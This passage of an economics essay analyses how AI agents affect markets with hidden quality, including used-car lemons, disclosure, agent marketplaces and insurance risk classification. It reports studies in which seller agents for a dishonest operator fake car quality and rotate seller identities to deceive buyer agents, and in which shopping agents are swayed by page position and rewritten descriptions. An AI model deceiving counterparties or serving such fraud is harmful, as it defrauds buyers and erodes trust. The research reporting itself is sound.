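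Faithful agents don't fix this failure if they know no more than their operators, and they can even cause it. If sellers didn't know the quality of their own cars, they would accept anything above 1,000, buyers would pay up to 1,500, and every car would sell. Agents that read the cars' sensors and told only the sellers what their cars were worth would make the market collapse as Akerlof described.

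### A rough check saves most of the market

Suppose every buyer's agent can tell from photographs and service records only whether a car's quality is above 1,000. The cars that pass have an average quality of 1,500, so they are worth an average of 2,250 to buyers. Even the owner of the best car will accept 2,000, so all of them sell. The cars that fail range from 0 to 1,000 and don't sell, as before, because at any price the cars on offer are worth on average only three-quarters of that price to buyers. The check recovers 375 of the 500 in surplus per car, since the better cars account for most of the surplus.

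A lower cut-off would do better. If a group of cars ranges from $L$ to $H$, buyers value the average one at $0.75(L+H)$. The owner of the best car will sell at that price as long as $H$ is at most three times $L$. With a cut-off of 667, every car above it sells, which recovers 89 per cent of the surplus. A second cut-off at 222 raises this to 99 per cent. So an agent can reduce the failure without valuing each car precisely, as long as it can separate very bad cars from the rest.

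### Why sellers may reveal quality themselves

A seller's agent may also reveal quality, even if its operator cares nothing for buyers. Suppose it can show buyers, at no cost, a mechanic's report that they can verify. The owner of the best car shows his report, and competing buyers bid the price up to 3,000. Buyers then expect less from the cars without reports, so the owner of the next-best car gains by showing his too. This continues until only the worst car has no report, and buyers can infer the quality of every car. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published this argument separately in 1981.

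An owner who sells at the buyer's full value gains half of $q$, so if a report costs 100, only owners of cars with $q$ above 200 will buy one. The other cars stay unsold, which loses little surplus. Spending on reports loses more, about 90 per car averaged over all cars, and leaves a net surplus of 405 out of a possible 500. If AI cut the cost of a report to 10, the net surplus would be about 490.

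*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that disclosure is often incomplete, because sellers publish favourable facts, bury unfavourable ones or make their products hard to compare. It cites studies of food labelling in which makers of healthy products disclosed voluntarily and makers of unhealthy ones often didn't. If Grossman and Milgrom's argument held fully, shoppers would assume the worst about an unlabelled product. Buyers' agents could apply this rule more consistently than people do. But the rule works only if the evidence is hard to forge and sellers are known to have it, since an honest seller who has lost his service records also has nothing to show.

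### When the buyer knows more than the seller

A buyer's agent may also know things the seller doesn't. Suppose a family is selling paintings from a late relative's house, and a dealer's agent can identify the artists from photographs. Akerlof's numbers stay the same, but now the buyer knows $q$ and the seller doesn't.

If the family asks for $p$, the dealer buys only when $1.5q$ is at least $p$. The paintings he buys have an average quality of $1{,}000 + p/3$, so an acceptance tells the family that they probably undervalued the painting. Their expected profit is

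$$\left(p - 1{,}000 - \frac{p}{3}\right)\left(1 - \frac{p}{3{,}000}\right),$$

which is highest at a price of 2,250. Only the best quarter of the paintings sell at that price.

| Who knows the quality | Average surplus when the seller names the price |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 500 |
| Only the seller | 0 |
| Only the buyer | 219 |
| Both sides | 500 |

So an agent that informs the buyer repairs the market if the seller already knew the quality, and damages it if neither side did. In the second case, the dealer's agent serves him well by raising his average gain from 0 to 94, but the family's gain falls from 500 to 125.

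Real agents will usually have partial information. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) study one buyer and one seller who may each see some signal of an item's quality and who differ in how much they care about quality. They ask how much of the possible surplus the two are sure to achieve, even in the worst equilibrium.

In one of their examples, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller learns only whether it falls below some low threshold, and the buyer learns nothing. The buyer may assume that anyone willing to sell has an item below the threshold. Owners of better items then cannot get an acceptable price and don't sell, which confirms the buyer's assumption. If one item in ten falls below the threshold, this equilibrium yields only 0.75 per cent of the possible surplus. The same market has much better equilibria, but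 nothing guarantees that traders will reach one of them. An agent that privately checks its operator's goods for a rare, serious defect could therefore make buyers suspicious of all of those goods.

Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that rare bad news is the main obstacle in such cases. If $\pi^-$ is the probability that the seller receives the worst possible signal and the buyer has no information, then under fairly mild assumptions about tastes and quality, every equilibrium achieves at least a share

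$$\frac{(\pi^-)^2}{4e}$$

of the possible surplus. If the buyer also has information, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the probability of the buyer's most optimistic signal. The reason is the one that troubled the family with the paintings: a seller must worry that an acceptance means the item is a rare treasure.

Even if half of all sellers receive the worst signal, the guarantee is only 2.3 per cent, although actual equilibria can do far better. In Akerlof's market each seller knows his car's exact quality, so any particular signal has zero probability and the guarantee is zero, which is consistent with the market's collapse.

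### Fake passes and fake sellers

Sellers' agents may also try to get past buyers' checks. Suppose buyers' agents use the cut-off of 1,000, but some sellers' agents can doctor the photographs and records of worse cars well enough to pass. If a fifth of the worse cars pass, the average passing car is still worth 2,000 to buyers, which is just enough for the owners of the best cars to sell. If slightly more pass, the best cars start to leave the market. If more than a quarter pass, there is no price at which both buyers and sellers will trade, and the market collapses.

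The seller's agent in this example faithfully serves a dishonest operator. Each false sale transfers money from the buyer to the seller, but it doesn't reduce total surplus, because even a bad car is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. The deadweight loss arises when honest owners stop selling.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market of this kind with language models as both buyers and sellers. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. Each round, a buyer saw up to five advertisements, with prices and sellers' ratings, and could buy at most one car. One dishonest operator controlled zero, three, six or nine of the sellers. All its cars were of the worst grade, worth about $5,000 each, but it advertised them as better ones, using a different writing style for each seller identity. When an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the operator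 replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

With three fake identities, the dishonest operator took less than 5 per cent of revenue, whichever of three models was buying. Its share was higher with six fakes and reached 10 to 17 per cent with nine. Those nine made up three-quarters of all sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the fakes. The number of bids also fell, from about ten per round with three fakes to six with nine. Caution may explain some of the drop, but with nine fakes there were also only three honest sellers left.

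The buyers had better evidence than they used. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the fakes' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't consistently choose by rating. Karten and colleagues then gave buyers a more sceptical prompt, which warned that some sellers misrepresent their cars and told buyers to compare each advertisement with the seller's rating and their own past purchases. With six fake identities and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer, this cut the dishonest operator's revenue share by about 30 per cent without much effect on the volume of trade. (The prompt also listed the usual price range for each grade of car, so the buyers may have benefited from the extra facts as well as the warning.)

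Buyers' average gain rose from deeply negative to nearly zero. A buyer can always get zero by buying nothing, so the original agents harmed their operators and the sceptical ones were hardly worth using.

### A price war among identical goods

The same study includes a market with no hidden quality, in which five firms sell the same product for a simulated year. Each unit costs 1, each firm pays overheads of 2 a day, and each customer compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest. When customers compared three firms, 87 per cent of those run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt after cutting prices below cost to undercut one another, and prices ended up at 3.4 times the unit cost. With GPT-5.4, 67 per cent failed and prices reached 3.7 times cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and they charged about 1.9 times cost.

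Karten and colleagues prompted some firms never to sell below cost or follow rivals' price cuts. Giving three of the five firms this prompt kept bankruptcies to 20 per cent or less when each customer checked only one firm. But more than 65 per cent of firms failed when customers compared all five, even if every firm had the prompt.

Some of these bankruptcies may have saved money, although the paper treats them as failures in themselves. The set-up allows one firm to serve every customer, which would make the other four firms' overheads unnecessary. The stable markets were also expensive for customers. With about 30 customers a day, a price of 1.33 would cover all five firms' costs before tax, but prices in those markets were between 1.45 and 2.69. The clearest failure is that the agents didn't serve their operators faithfully, since few operators want an agent to sell at a loss until the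 firm goes bankrupt.

Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for good results in these markets. After training, 68 per cent of its untrained competitors survived in the price-war market, up from none. As a car buyer, it detected 92 per cent of fake identities, up from 88 per cent, even as their number rose from three to about seven during training. It scored 0.79 on a combined measure of stability, integrity, welfare and profit, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4. That lead is less impressive than it looks, because the training rewarded some of the same things that the score measures. The model also trained against a fixed opponent, whereas a real fraudster would adapt.

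### What later buyers learn

Buyers learn about quality from earlier buyers as well as from their own checks. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace where customers arrive one after another, each looking for a firm that meets a particular need. A customer pays to check a firm against a list of requirements before buying, and the marketplace passes the results on to later customers. If a good firm has enough bad luck early on, customers stop checking it and never find out that it is good.

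In this model, cheaper checks always help in the long run if prices stay fixed. They make customers more willing to check firms with a few bad results, so fewer good firms disappear. But more thorough checks can do harm if the marketplace records only whether a firm passed overall.

Suppose a caterer is equally likely to be popular, with a menu that suits 80 per cent of customers, or niche, with a menu that suits 20 per cent. Agents stop checking a caterer once the chance that it is popular falls below 15 per cent. If they check only the menu, they drop a popular caterer when its failures outnumber its passes by two, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. Now suppose they also check whether the caterer can handle the guests' allergies, which either kind can do half the time. A popular caterer then fails 60 per cent of checks instead of 20 per cent. If later agents see only whether a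 caterer passed or failed, they can't tell whether the menu or the allergies caused a failure, and the chance that they drop a popular caterer rises to about 14 per cent. If the marketplace records which requirement failed, the chance stays at about 6 per cent.

Lucier and colleagues' simulations show a similar pattern in a market with 15 firms and 5,000 customers. When agents checked all five requirements, customers at the end were willing to check an average of 13.3 firms if the marketplace recorded each result, but only 6.7 if it recorded passes and failures. More thorough checks still made the average customer better off under both systems, because avoiding bad matches helped customers more than the lost information hurt them.

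Thorough checks can also raise prices. If a customer's agent rules out more firms, each remaining firm faces fewer rivals for that customer and can charge more. Lucier and colleagues construct a case in which this leaves customers worse off even though the marketplace records everything and no firm disappears.

The model assumes that agents honestly report what they find. But reporting helps only later customers, so a faithful agent has as little reason to report as the programmer's agent had to publish its solution. If agents keep their results private, each new customer's agent may have to repeat the same checks.

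### How faithful are today's shopping agents?

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows. The newest models almost always followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand. They did worse when one product was obviously the right choice but no instruction pointed to it. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 missed it about 15 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29 per cent. The models made fewer errors when the differences were larger.

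A product's position on the page also affected the models' choices. Other things equal, Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as one directly below it. GPT-4.1 tended to choose products in the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash those on the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they read a plain list of data instead of a page. Few shoppers want their agents to choose this way, and a marketplace could profit by selling the favoured positions.

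Sellers can also exploit the way shopping agents respond to product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's agent competitors' sales data and had it rewrite product descriptions. One round of rewriting significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. The product stayed the same, so a seller may find it cheaper to improve the description than the product.

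*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lets customers' agents search for businesses such as Mexican restaurants, question the businesses' agents and place orders. Their questions could uncover details that no listing contains. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. If a restaurant can win an order by replying first, an agent that serves it faithfully will spend money on speed, and the restaurant has little reason to improve its food.

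These tests used models from 2025, and newer releases made fewer errors than older ones in the same study. Perfectly faithful agents would make none of these mistakes, but they could still buy a bad car if a seller's agent hid the fault well enough.

### Choosing an agent

A shopper who wants an agent to judge product quality must first judge the quality of the agent. She may find it hard to tell a reliable agent from a careless one, or from one that favours sellers who pay the company that supplies it.

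Erlei and colleagues tested how people handle hidden quality by asking 330 participants to make 30 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or pass the question to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

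Without any information about the systems, participants chose bad ones about as often as if they had picked at random. They passed fewer questions to the systems when bad ones were more common, but they cut back much too little. Some groups saw an accuracy label, but a third of the bad systems also had a high score. When three systems were bad, one with a high score had an 88 per cent chance of being good, compared with 25 per cent when nine were bad. The label helped participants answer about 1.2 more questions out of ten correctly when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were, but made no clear difference when nine were.

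Another group had full information in the market with nine bad systems, so they could always identify the good one. They still used AI for only 58 per cent of the questions, although few people could match the good system's 90 per cent accuracy. The experiment fixed prices and the number of bad systems, so it couldn't show whether good suppliers would leave, as they do in Akerlof's market. It may also overstate the harm from bad systems, because they were wrong on 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions. That is much worse than guessing, and a user who recognized a bad system could do the opposite of what it advised.

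Agents that hire other agents have a similar problem. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that the main protocols for connecting agents describe what an agent can do and how to call it, but have no field for how often it succeeds. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish identical descriptions. Errors also accumulate when agents work in a chain. If three agents each do their part correctly 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole job is right only 61 per cent of the time.

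Mittal proposes that agents publish reproducible test results, that callers test them on tasks with known answers, and that an agent's track record expire when its supplier changes the underlying model. He argues that these measures separate good agents from bad ones if keeping up a false claim costs more than it earns, but he has not tested them. His proposal also depends on agents keeping the same identity, and the dishonest operator in Agent Bazaar replaced its identities.

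Suppose a false claim earns an agent's operator 100 per job and callers discover it after five jobs. A dishonest operator then makes 500 from each new identity. A deposit of more than 500, which the operator forfeits when callers discover the fraud, would remove the profit. Honest operators would get their deposits back, but somebody would have to decide whether a bad result was fraud or an honest mistake.

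## What does accurate risk prediction do to insurance?

Insurance works because people pay premiums before anyone knows who will need the money. Better prediction can undermine this in two ways, both of which economists call unravelling. If customers can predict their own risk but insurers can't use the same information, low-risk people stop buying and premiums rise for everyone else. This is adverse selection, which also empties the used-car market in Akerlof's model. If insurers can predict the risk too, they can match each person's premium to it, so nobody has a reason to drop out. But this practice, called risk classification, replaces the shared pool with many separate prices, and people are no longer protected against turning out to be a bad risk.

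### When only customers can predict

Suppose people's expected insurance claims for next year are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. Each person knows their own figure and would pay up to 1.25 times that amount for cover. Insurers can't tell customers apart, so they charge everyone the same premium, and competition keeps it equal to buyers' average claims.

A premium of $500 would cover the average person's claims. But at that price only people with expected claims above $400 buy, and their claims average $700. If insurers raise the premium to $700, only people above $560 buy, and the average rises to $780. At any premium $P$, the buyers' expected claims range from $0.8P$ to 1,000, so the premium settles where

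$$P = \frac{0.8P + 1{,}000}{2},$$

which gives a premium of about $833. Only the riskiest third of people stay insured. Insuring everyone would produce an average surplus of $125 per person, but this market produces only $69.

Customers' AI agents could cause an insurance market to fail. If people knew only that the average person claims $500, each would pay up to $625 for cover and everyone would buy it. An agent that worked out its user's risk from medical records and daily habits would faithfully advise a low-risk user to cancel.

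### Policies that make customers sort themselves

Insurers can respond by offering a choice between full cover at a high price and limited cover at a low one. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) showed how such a choice can reveal which customers are risky.

Suppose everyone has $20,000 and might lose $10,000. Half the people have a 1 per cent chance of the loss and half have an 11 per cent chance, and only they know which group they are in. Suppose also that their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, a common way of describing moderate dislike of risk. Insurers offer full cover for $1,100, the expected claims of a high-risk person. They also sell cover at 1 cent per dollar, the right price for low-risk people, but limit the amount so that high-risk people don't want it. The limit $I$ satisfies

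$$0.11 \ln(10{,}000 + 0.99I) + 0.89 \ln(20{,}000 - 0.01I) = \ln 18{,}900.$$

The left side is a high-risk person's expected utility with the limited policy, and the right side is their utility with full cover. The solution is about $2,080, so low-risk people can insure only a fifth of their possible loss. Each of them is as well off as they would be with full cover at their own fair price of $100 but about $21 less money. High-risk people lose nothing, since they get full cover at a fair price.

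This arrangement works only if insurers know how much cover a customer has bought elsewhere. Otherwise, a high-risk person's agent could buy the limited policy from five insurers and get full cover for about $100 instead of $1,100.

Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that some markets have no equilibrium. If very few people are high-risk, low-risk people would rather share a premium with them than accept limited cover. But another insurer could then attract the low-risk customers with slightly less cover at a lower price, and the shared policy would lose money.

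### Genetic scores

Genetic tests could soon give customers much better predictions of their disease risk than insurers are allowed to use. Most common diseases depend on many small genetic differences, which researchers combine into a score called a polygenic index. In *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024) used health and genetic data on nearly 500,000 people in the UK Biobank to estimate how such predictions would affect critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum on diagnosis of a serious disease.

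A hypothetical policy pays $100,000 if a man who buys it at 35 gets prostate cancer by 65. Among men whom an insurer would charge the same price, the average expected claim is about $5,200. Under the lower of two estimates of how accurate future risk scores will be, the expected claim would be $400 for a man at the 5th percentile of risk and $16,500 for a man at the 95th. If both men knew this, the lower-risk man would have little reason to buy at the shared price.

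Azevedo and colleagues measure adverse selection roughly as how much riskier the average buyer is than the least risky one. In the earlier example this gap is 25 per cent, since the average buyer has expected claims of $833 and the least risky buyer $667. People stay in the market only if willing to pay that much more than their own expected claims. The following figures are the smallest gap that anyone in the lower-risk four-fifths of customers would face.

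| Policy | No genetic scores | Today's scores | Future scores, lower estimate | Future scores, upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 6% | 60% | 87% | 427% |
| Several diseases, men | 9% | 31% | 54% | 244% |
| Several diseases, women | 9% | 27% | 46% | 146% |

Marginal Revolution's *Genetic Prediction and Adverse Selection* (2025) treats the paper as an urgent warning and argues that today's scores are already good enough to threaten the market. They may be for some policies that cover a single disease. But real policies usually cover several diseases, and for those the gaps with today's scores resemble gaps in markets that have survived. These estimates also assume that every customer knows their score, but few do today.

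The future figures are more worrying but less certain, because they assume that scores will capture all the inherited risk that DNA or twin studies detect. Azevedo and colleagues still find high levels of selection even if only half of customers know their future scores. People seem to act on such knowledge. In one study the paper cites, carriers of the gene variant for Huntington's disease were five times as likely as others to own long-term care insurance.

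### When insurers can predict too

In the earlier example, one group has a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 and the other has an 11 per cent chance. If insurers can tell the groups apart, they will sell full cover to the low-risk group for $100 and to the high-risk group for $1,100. Everyone is then fully insured, including the low-risk people who previously had to accept limited cover.

But now suppose people have to choose a system before they know their group. If insurers charge everyone the average expected claim of $600, each person ends up with $19,400. With separate prices, each has an equal chance of ending up with $19,900 or $18,900. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth the same as a certain

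$$\sqrt{19{,}900 \times 18{,}900} \approx 19{,}394.$$

So separate prices hurt each person as much as a certain loss of about $6. For modest differences in price, this cost is roughly the variance of the premiums divided by twice a person's wealth, here $500^2/(2 \times 19{,}400)$. Doubling the spread of premiums roughly quadruples the cost. If insurers could predict exactly who would suffer the loss, they would charge those people the full $10,000 and everyone else nothing.

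| What insurers can predict | Premiums | Cost to each person before they know their risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average | $600 | $0 |
| Half at 1% risk, half at 11% | $100 or $1,100 | $6 |
| Nine-tenths at 1%, one-tenth at 51% | $100 or $5,100 | $68 |
| Exactly who will suffer the loss | $0 or $10,000 | $215 |

With perfect prediction, people are no better off than if insurance didn't exist. Hirshleifer (1971) argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that a community should pay an outsider nothing to tell everyone in advance which future will occur, if people can't use the news to produce more or prevent harm. Economists call the loss of insurance through early information the Hirshleifer effect.

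Once people know their risk groups, charging each group a separate premium is Pareto efficient, because returning to a shared premium would help high-risk people only by making low-risk people pay more. Whether separate premiums count as a market failure therefore depends on whether efficiency is judged before or after people learn their risk. They are inefficient only when judged beforehand, when people would like to insure against being classified as high-risk. Once an insurer has classified them, it is too late to buy that insurance.

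The pool can break up even if insurers never demand data. A careful driver's agent can offer to share her driving record in return for a lower price, which gives other drivers a reason to do the same, as happened with the used-car owners and their mechanics' reports. Each agent serves its user, but together they remove a protection that all the users might have wanted before they knew their own risk.

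Perfect prediction is a theoretical limit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that an insurer can never calculate the risk of a unique individual, only that of a class of similar people. An insurer can observe whether someone's house burned down, but not how likely the fire was. But more data make the classes narrower, and the table suggests that the cost rises steeply once insurers can identify a small, very high-risk group.

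### Prices that encourage prevention

Classification can still make people better off, even judged before they know their risk, if it leads them to prevent losses. Suppose high-risk people can spend $200 on an alarm that reduces their risk from 11 to 7 per cent. The alarm saves $400 in expected claims. But if everyone pays the same premium whatever they do, the saving is spread across the whole pool, so nobody buys one.

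With separate prices, a high-risk person pays $200 for the alarm and $700 for insurance. People who don't yet know their group would value this arrangement as much as having $19,496 for certain, which is $96 more than with a shared premium and no alarms. They would do slightly better if the insurer fitted the alarms itself and charged everyone $500, leaving each person with $19,500. The insurer would then use its predictions to prevent losses but not to set prices. But unless everyone had to buy the policy, a rival could attract the low-risk customers by charging them $100.

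Car insurance provides some evidence on these gains. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies an American insurer that invited new customers to plug in a device that recorded their driving for up to six months. In data on more than a million drivers, those who accepted became 30 per cent safer while the device was on. They also remained less risky than others after it came off, so the insurer learned something lasting about them.

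The programme increased total surplus by $13.30 per driver per year, or 1.7 per cent of the premium. Safer driving accounted for 64 per cent of the gain and more accurate prices for most of the rest. The gain was small partly because few drivers took part. The average driver would have paid $93 to avoid monitoring, which may reflect a dislike of surveillance or of having to drive more carefully. Competitors also offered cheap policies without monitoring, so the insurer couldn't charge unmonitored drivers much more, and the pool of unmonitored drivers didn't unravel.

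AI agents could weaken these limits. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver gives up $284 a year by not taking better offers from other insurers. An agent that compared offers and switched insurers automatically could recover much of that money, but it would also help insurers sort drivers by risk. It could do less about the $93 if its user simply disliked being watched.

The insurer also kept the driving data to itself, which allowed it to charge safe drivers more than it cost to insure them. Requiring it to share the data with competitors would lower these prices. But Jin and Vasserman calculate that the insurer would then have less reason to offer discounts for monitoring, so fewer drivers would take part and consumers would be worse off overall.

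### Pricing wildfire risk

Home insurers can now use catastrophe models to estimate wildfire losses for individual properties. These models simulate thousands of possible fire seasons and combine them with details such as a house's age, materials and surroundings. *Welfare Impacts of Climate Risk Classification* (Boomhower and Fowlie, 2025) uses such estimates for about 100,000 California homes, chosen and weighted to represent 2.7 million. The average expected loss was about $219 a year, but the typical home's was about $60, because a few homes face very large risks.

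If insurers replaced a single price per dollar of cover for all these homes with prices that vary between small neighbourhoods, premiums would fall by about $200 a year for much of the lower-risk half, but rise by $843 at the 95th percentile and by about $2,000 at the 99th.

Accurate prices would also make it worthwhile for more owners to replace flammable mulch and fencing near their houses. With one price for everyone, almost no high-risk owner would do so, because the premium saving would be too small. Boomhower and Fowlie estimate that setting a separate price for each square of land about a kilometre wide would reduce the present value of expected losses from $21.1 billion to $17.8 billion, while owners would spend $1.7 billion on the changes. The net gain would be $1.6 billion, or about $600 per home.

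The gain seems much larger than the average cost of wider variation in premiums. Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year and has the same logarithmic utility as before. A rough calculation from the study's price distribution puts the cost of not knowing which premium it will face at about $2 a year, or $35 in present value over 40 years. Boomhower and Fowlie optimistically assume that owners invest whenever it pays, but even a tenth of the estimated gain would exceed $35.

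However, the burden falls more heavily on poorer households. Per dollar of coverage, households in the top 10% nationally by income face about half the wildfire risk of those in the bottom 40%. Finer pricing would save the richest households about $100 a year on average and charge poorer ones about $10 more. Some low-income owners in dangerous places would face much larger increases. Grants for prevention could help them without weakening the incentive to protect their homes.

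*Wildfire Insurance, Information, and Self-Protection* (Boomhower, Fowlie and Plantinga, 2023) notes that insurers can increasingly monitor what owners do to protect their homes. Aerial photographs, for example, can show whether somebody has cleared the brush around a house. An insurer that checks this can offer a lower price to owners who have done the work, instead of charging the whole neighbourhood the same price. But there seems to be little public evidence on how accurately insurers read these images or how often owners respond to the lower price.

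### When some insurers predict better than others

Better prediction can also raise prices if only one insurer has it. Suppose expected losses are $200 for half the homes in an area and $1,000 for the other half. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges $600. A competitor with a detailed model charges slightly less and insures only the safe homes, so the uninformed insurer loses an average of $400 per policy. To avoid this, it has to charge $1,000 or leave the area. The informed insurer can then charge even the safe homes almost $1,000. If both insurers had the model, competition would bring the safe homes' premium down to $200.

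An insurer that knows less about risk than its competitors tends to win the customers they don't want, a problem economists call the winner's curse. *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) found prices consistent with this in California. Insurers with cruder measures of wildfire risk charged relatively high prices in dangerous areas or didn't sell there at all. Price regulation and the cost of holding reserves may also affect these decisions, but differences in reserve costs are a less likely explanation because the insurers in the study had similar credit ratings and loss ratios.

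General-purpose AI models could narrow the information gap between insurers. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) suggests that these models could use information insurers already hold but reduce to a few variables. More insurers could then distinguish safe customers from risky ones, which would reduce the winner's curse but also speed up classification. If many insurers used the same model, they could make the same mistakes.

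Some of the recent rise in premiums has causes other than better prediction. In *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, Keys and Mulder (2024) studied over 74 million American home insurance premiums from 2014 to 2024 and found that the extra premium for a given increase in disaster risk had doubled. They attribute part of this to a higher price for bearing catastrophic risk in global capital markets.

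### Mandates, shared prices and long contracts

A government can stop adverse selection by requiring everyone to buy insurance. In the example with expected claims between $0 and $1,000, a compulsory premium of $500 would raise the average surplus from $69 to $125. But the 40 per cent of people with expected claims below $400 would pay more than the cover is worth to them. The government could compensate them with subsidies if the taxes needed didn't cause too much waste.

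Another remedy is community rating, which requires insurers to charge people the same premium whatever their health or other risks. This protects people from classification, but if they can choose not to buy, it also recreates the conditions for adverse selection. Insurers also still have a reason to attract healthy customers, for example by offering good gym discounts and poor cancer care. Governments can counter this by moving money from insurers with low-risk customers to those with high-risk ones. Accurate prediction helps regulators calculate these transfers, and they can use it without letting it affect anyone's premium.

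Banning insurers from using certain data works best when customers don't have the data either, or have to buy insurance. If genetic scores become accurate and insurance stays voluntary, Azevedo and colleagues warn that a ban could leave some people worse off and nobody better off, because coverage might disappear even for the people the ban was meant to protect. But if insurers can use test results, people may refuse a useful medical test because a bad result would raise their premiums.

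Less precise prices don't necessarily treat protected groups more equally. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) compared several ways of merging risk classes. In its case study, broader classes made it harder to infer a customer's group from their premium, but they also widened the differences between groups in how far the average premium departed from the risk-based price. For example, if most members of a group are low-risk, merging them with riskier people makes the group pay more than its claims cost.

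Long-term contracts can protect people from classification if they sign early enough. In the example with two risk groups, someone who doesn't yet know their group could pay $500 now for the right to buy full cover later for $100. Low-risk people would have no reason to leave, since no other insurer could charge them less, and high-risk people would avoid the $1,100 premium. Everyone would end up with $19,400, as they would with a shared premium. Alex Tabarrok similarly proposed in 1994 that people insure themselves against a bad result before taking a genetic test.

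The upfront payment matters more if customers have faithful agents. If the contract charged everyone $600 later, an agent that learned its user was low-risk would switch them to another insurer's $100 policy, and the first insurer would lose money on the customers who stayed. People also need enough cash to pay in advance and an insurer they trust to still exist decades later. They must also sign before anyone can predict their risk, which for inherited diseases could eventually mean before birth.

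Some markets already use such contracts. Azevedo and colleagues note that critical illness insurers typically guarantee renewal at a premium set in advance, often until age 65. American car insurance has no long-term commitment, and drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study could leave every six months.

### The rules in 2026

American health insurance combines several of these remedies. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers selling to individuals must accept every applicant and can vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, location and family size. The federal penalty for going without insurance has been zero since 2019, although a few states, including California and Massachusetts, have their own.

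The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, a 2008 US federal law, bans health insurers from using genetic information but doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Many states have added rules for these, but the protection varies. Anya Prince and Theresa Eckel of the University of Iowa reviewed the state laws in *Science*. Europa Press' *Estados Unidos reabre el debate sobre la privacidad genética* reports that they found some laws ban insurers only from cancelling cover because of genetic information, so insurers can still use it to set premiums. Other laws protect a person's own results but not those of relatives.

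California's AB 1798 became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1798* (2026). The California Department of Insurance (2026) described the bill as stopping life and disability insurers from using certain genetic test results of people without symptoms. ACLI, the life insurers' trade association, opposed tighter limits. It argues in *Restricting Underwriting Could Cost California Taxpayers Billions* that such limits could push people from private cover onto public programmes, and that existing rules already prevent insurers from forcing applicants to take a test. Adverse selection makes a shift to public programmes plausible, but the evidence on today's genetic scores doesn't show that it is imminent.

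Genetic privacy laws may also miss other predictive tests. Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026) describes gaps in protection for people who take tests for early signs of diseases such as Alzheimer's. These tests can detect proteins in the blood instead of reading genes. Illinois has extended its genetic privacy law to cover biomarker information from 1 January 2027, according to Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's*.

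States also regulate car and home insurance prices. When Jin and Vasserman wrote in 2021, 15 states explicitly banned insurers from adjusting premiums according to what customers would tolerate rather than their risk. California is now moving to ban the use of marital status in car insurance, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Could marital status be the next insurance rating factor to fall?*, but its wildfire reforms allow more use of catastrophe models. Many homeowners there already rely on the FAIR Plan, which provides fire insurance to people who can't buy it elsewhere. InsuranceNewsNet reports that the number of homes the plan insures has risen by 146 per cent since 2022. Since 2021, a broader Colorado rule on algorithms has barred insurers from using outside consumer data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and similar traits.

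European Union countries share some rules but differ on genetic data. Since December 2012, insurers throughout the Union have been barred from charging men and women different premiums for new policies. France bans insurers from using genetic information. The Netherlands and Sweden generally do too, but allow exceptions for large policies or certain disorders. The Netherlands also requires residents to buy basic health insurance, makes insurers accept them at a shared premium, and compensates insurers whose customers are riskier.

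The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it assesses individuals' risk or sets their premiums for life and health insurance. It will require suppliers to document and test these systems and allow for human oversight. But it doesn't limit how precisely an insurer may predict a customer's risk, so an accurate and well-documented model could still split a pool into groups that pay very different prices.

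## Which risks and claims have no market at all?

The economy that Arrow and Debreu described has what economists call complete markets, where people can buy or sell every good for delivery at every future date in every possible event. An umbrella delivered next July if it rains is a different good from one delivered if it stays dry, and each has its own price today. With complete markets, a worker could buy income that arrives only if she loses her job to AI, and a laboratory's neighbours could charge it today for the risk of an accident next year.

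With 1,000 goods and 20 yes-or-no events, this economy needs about a billion prices. Arrow showed that people need fewer markets if they can foresee later prices and buy a separate claim to money for each combination of events, but that still requires about a million claims.

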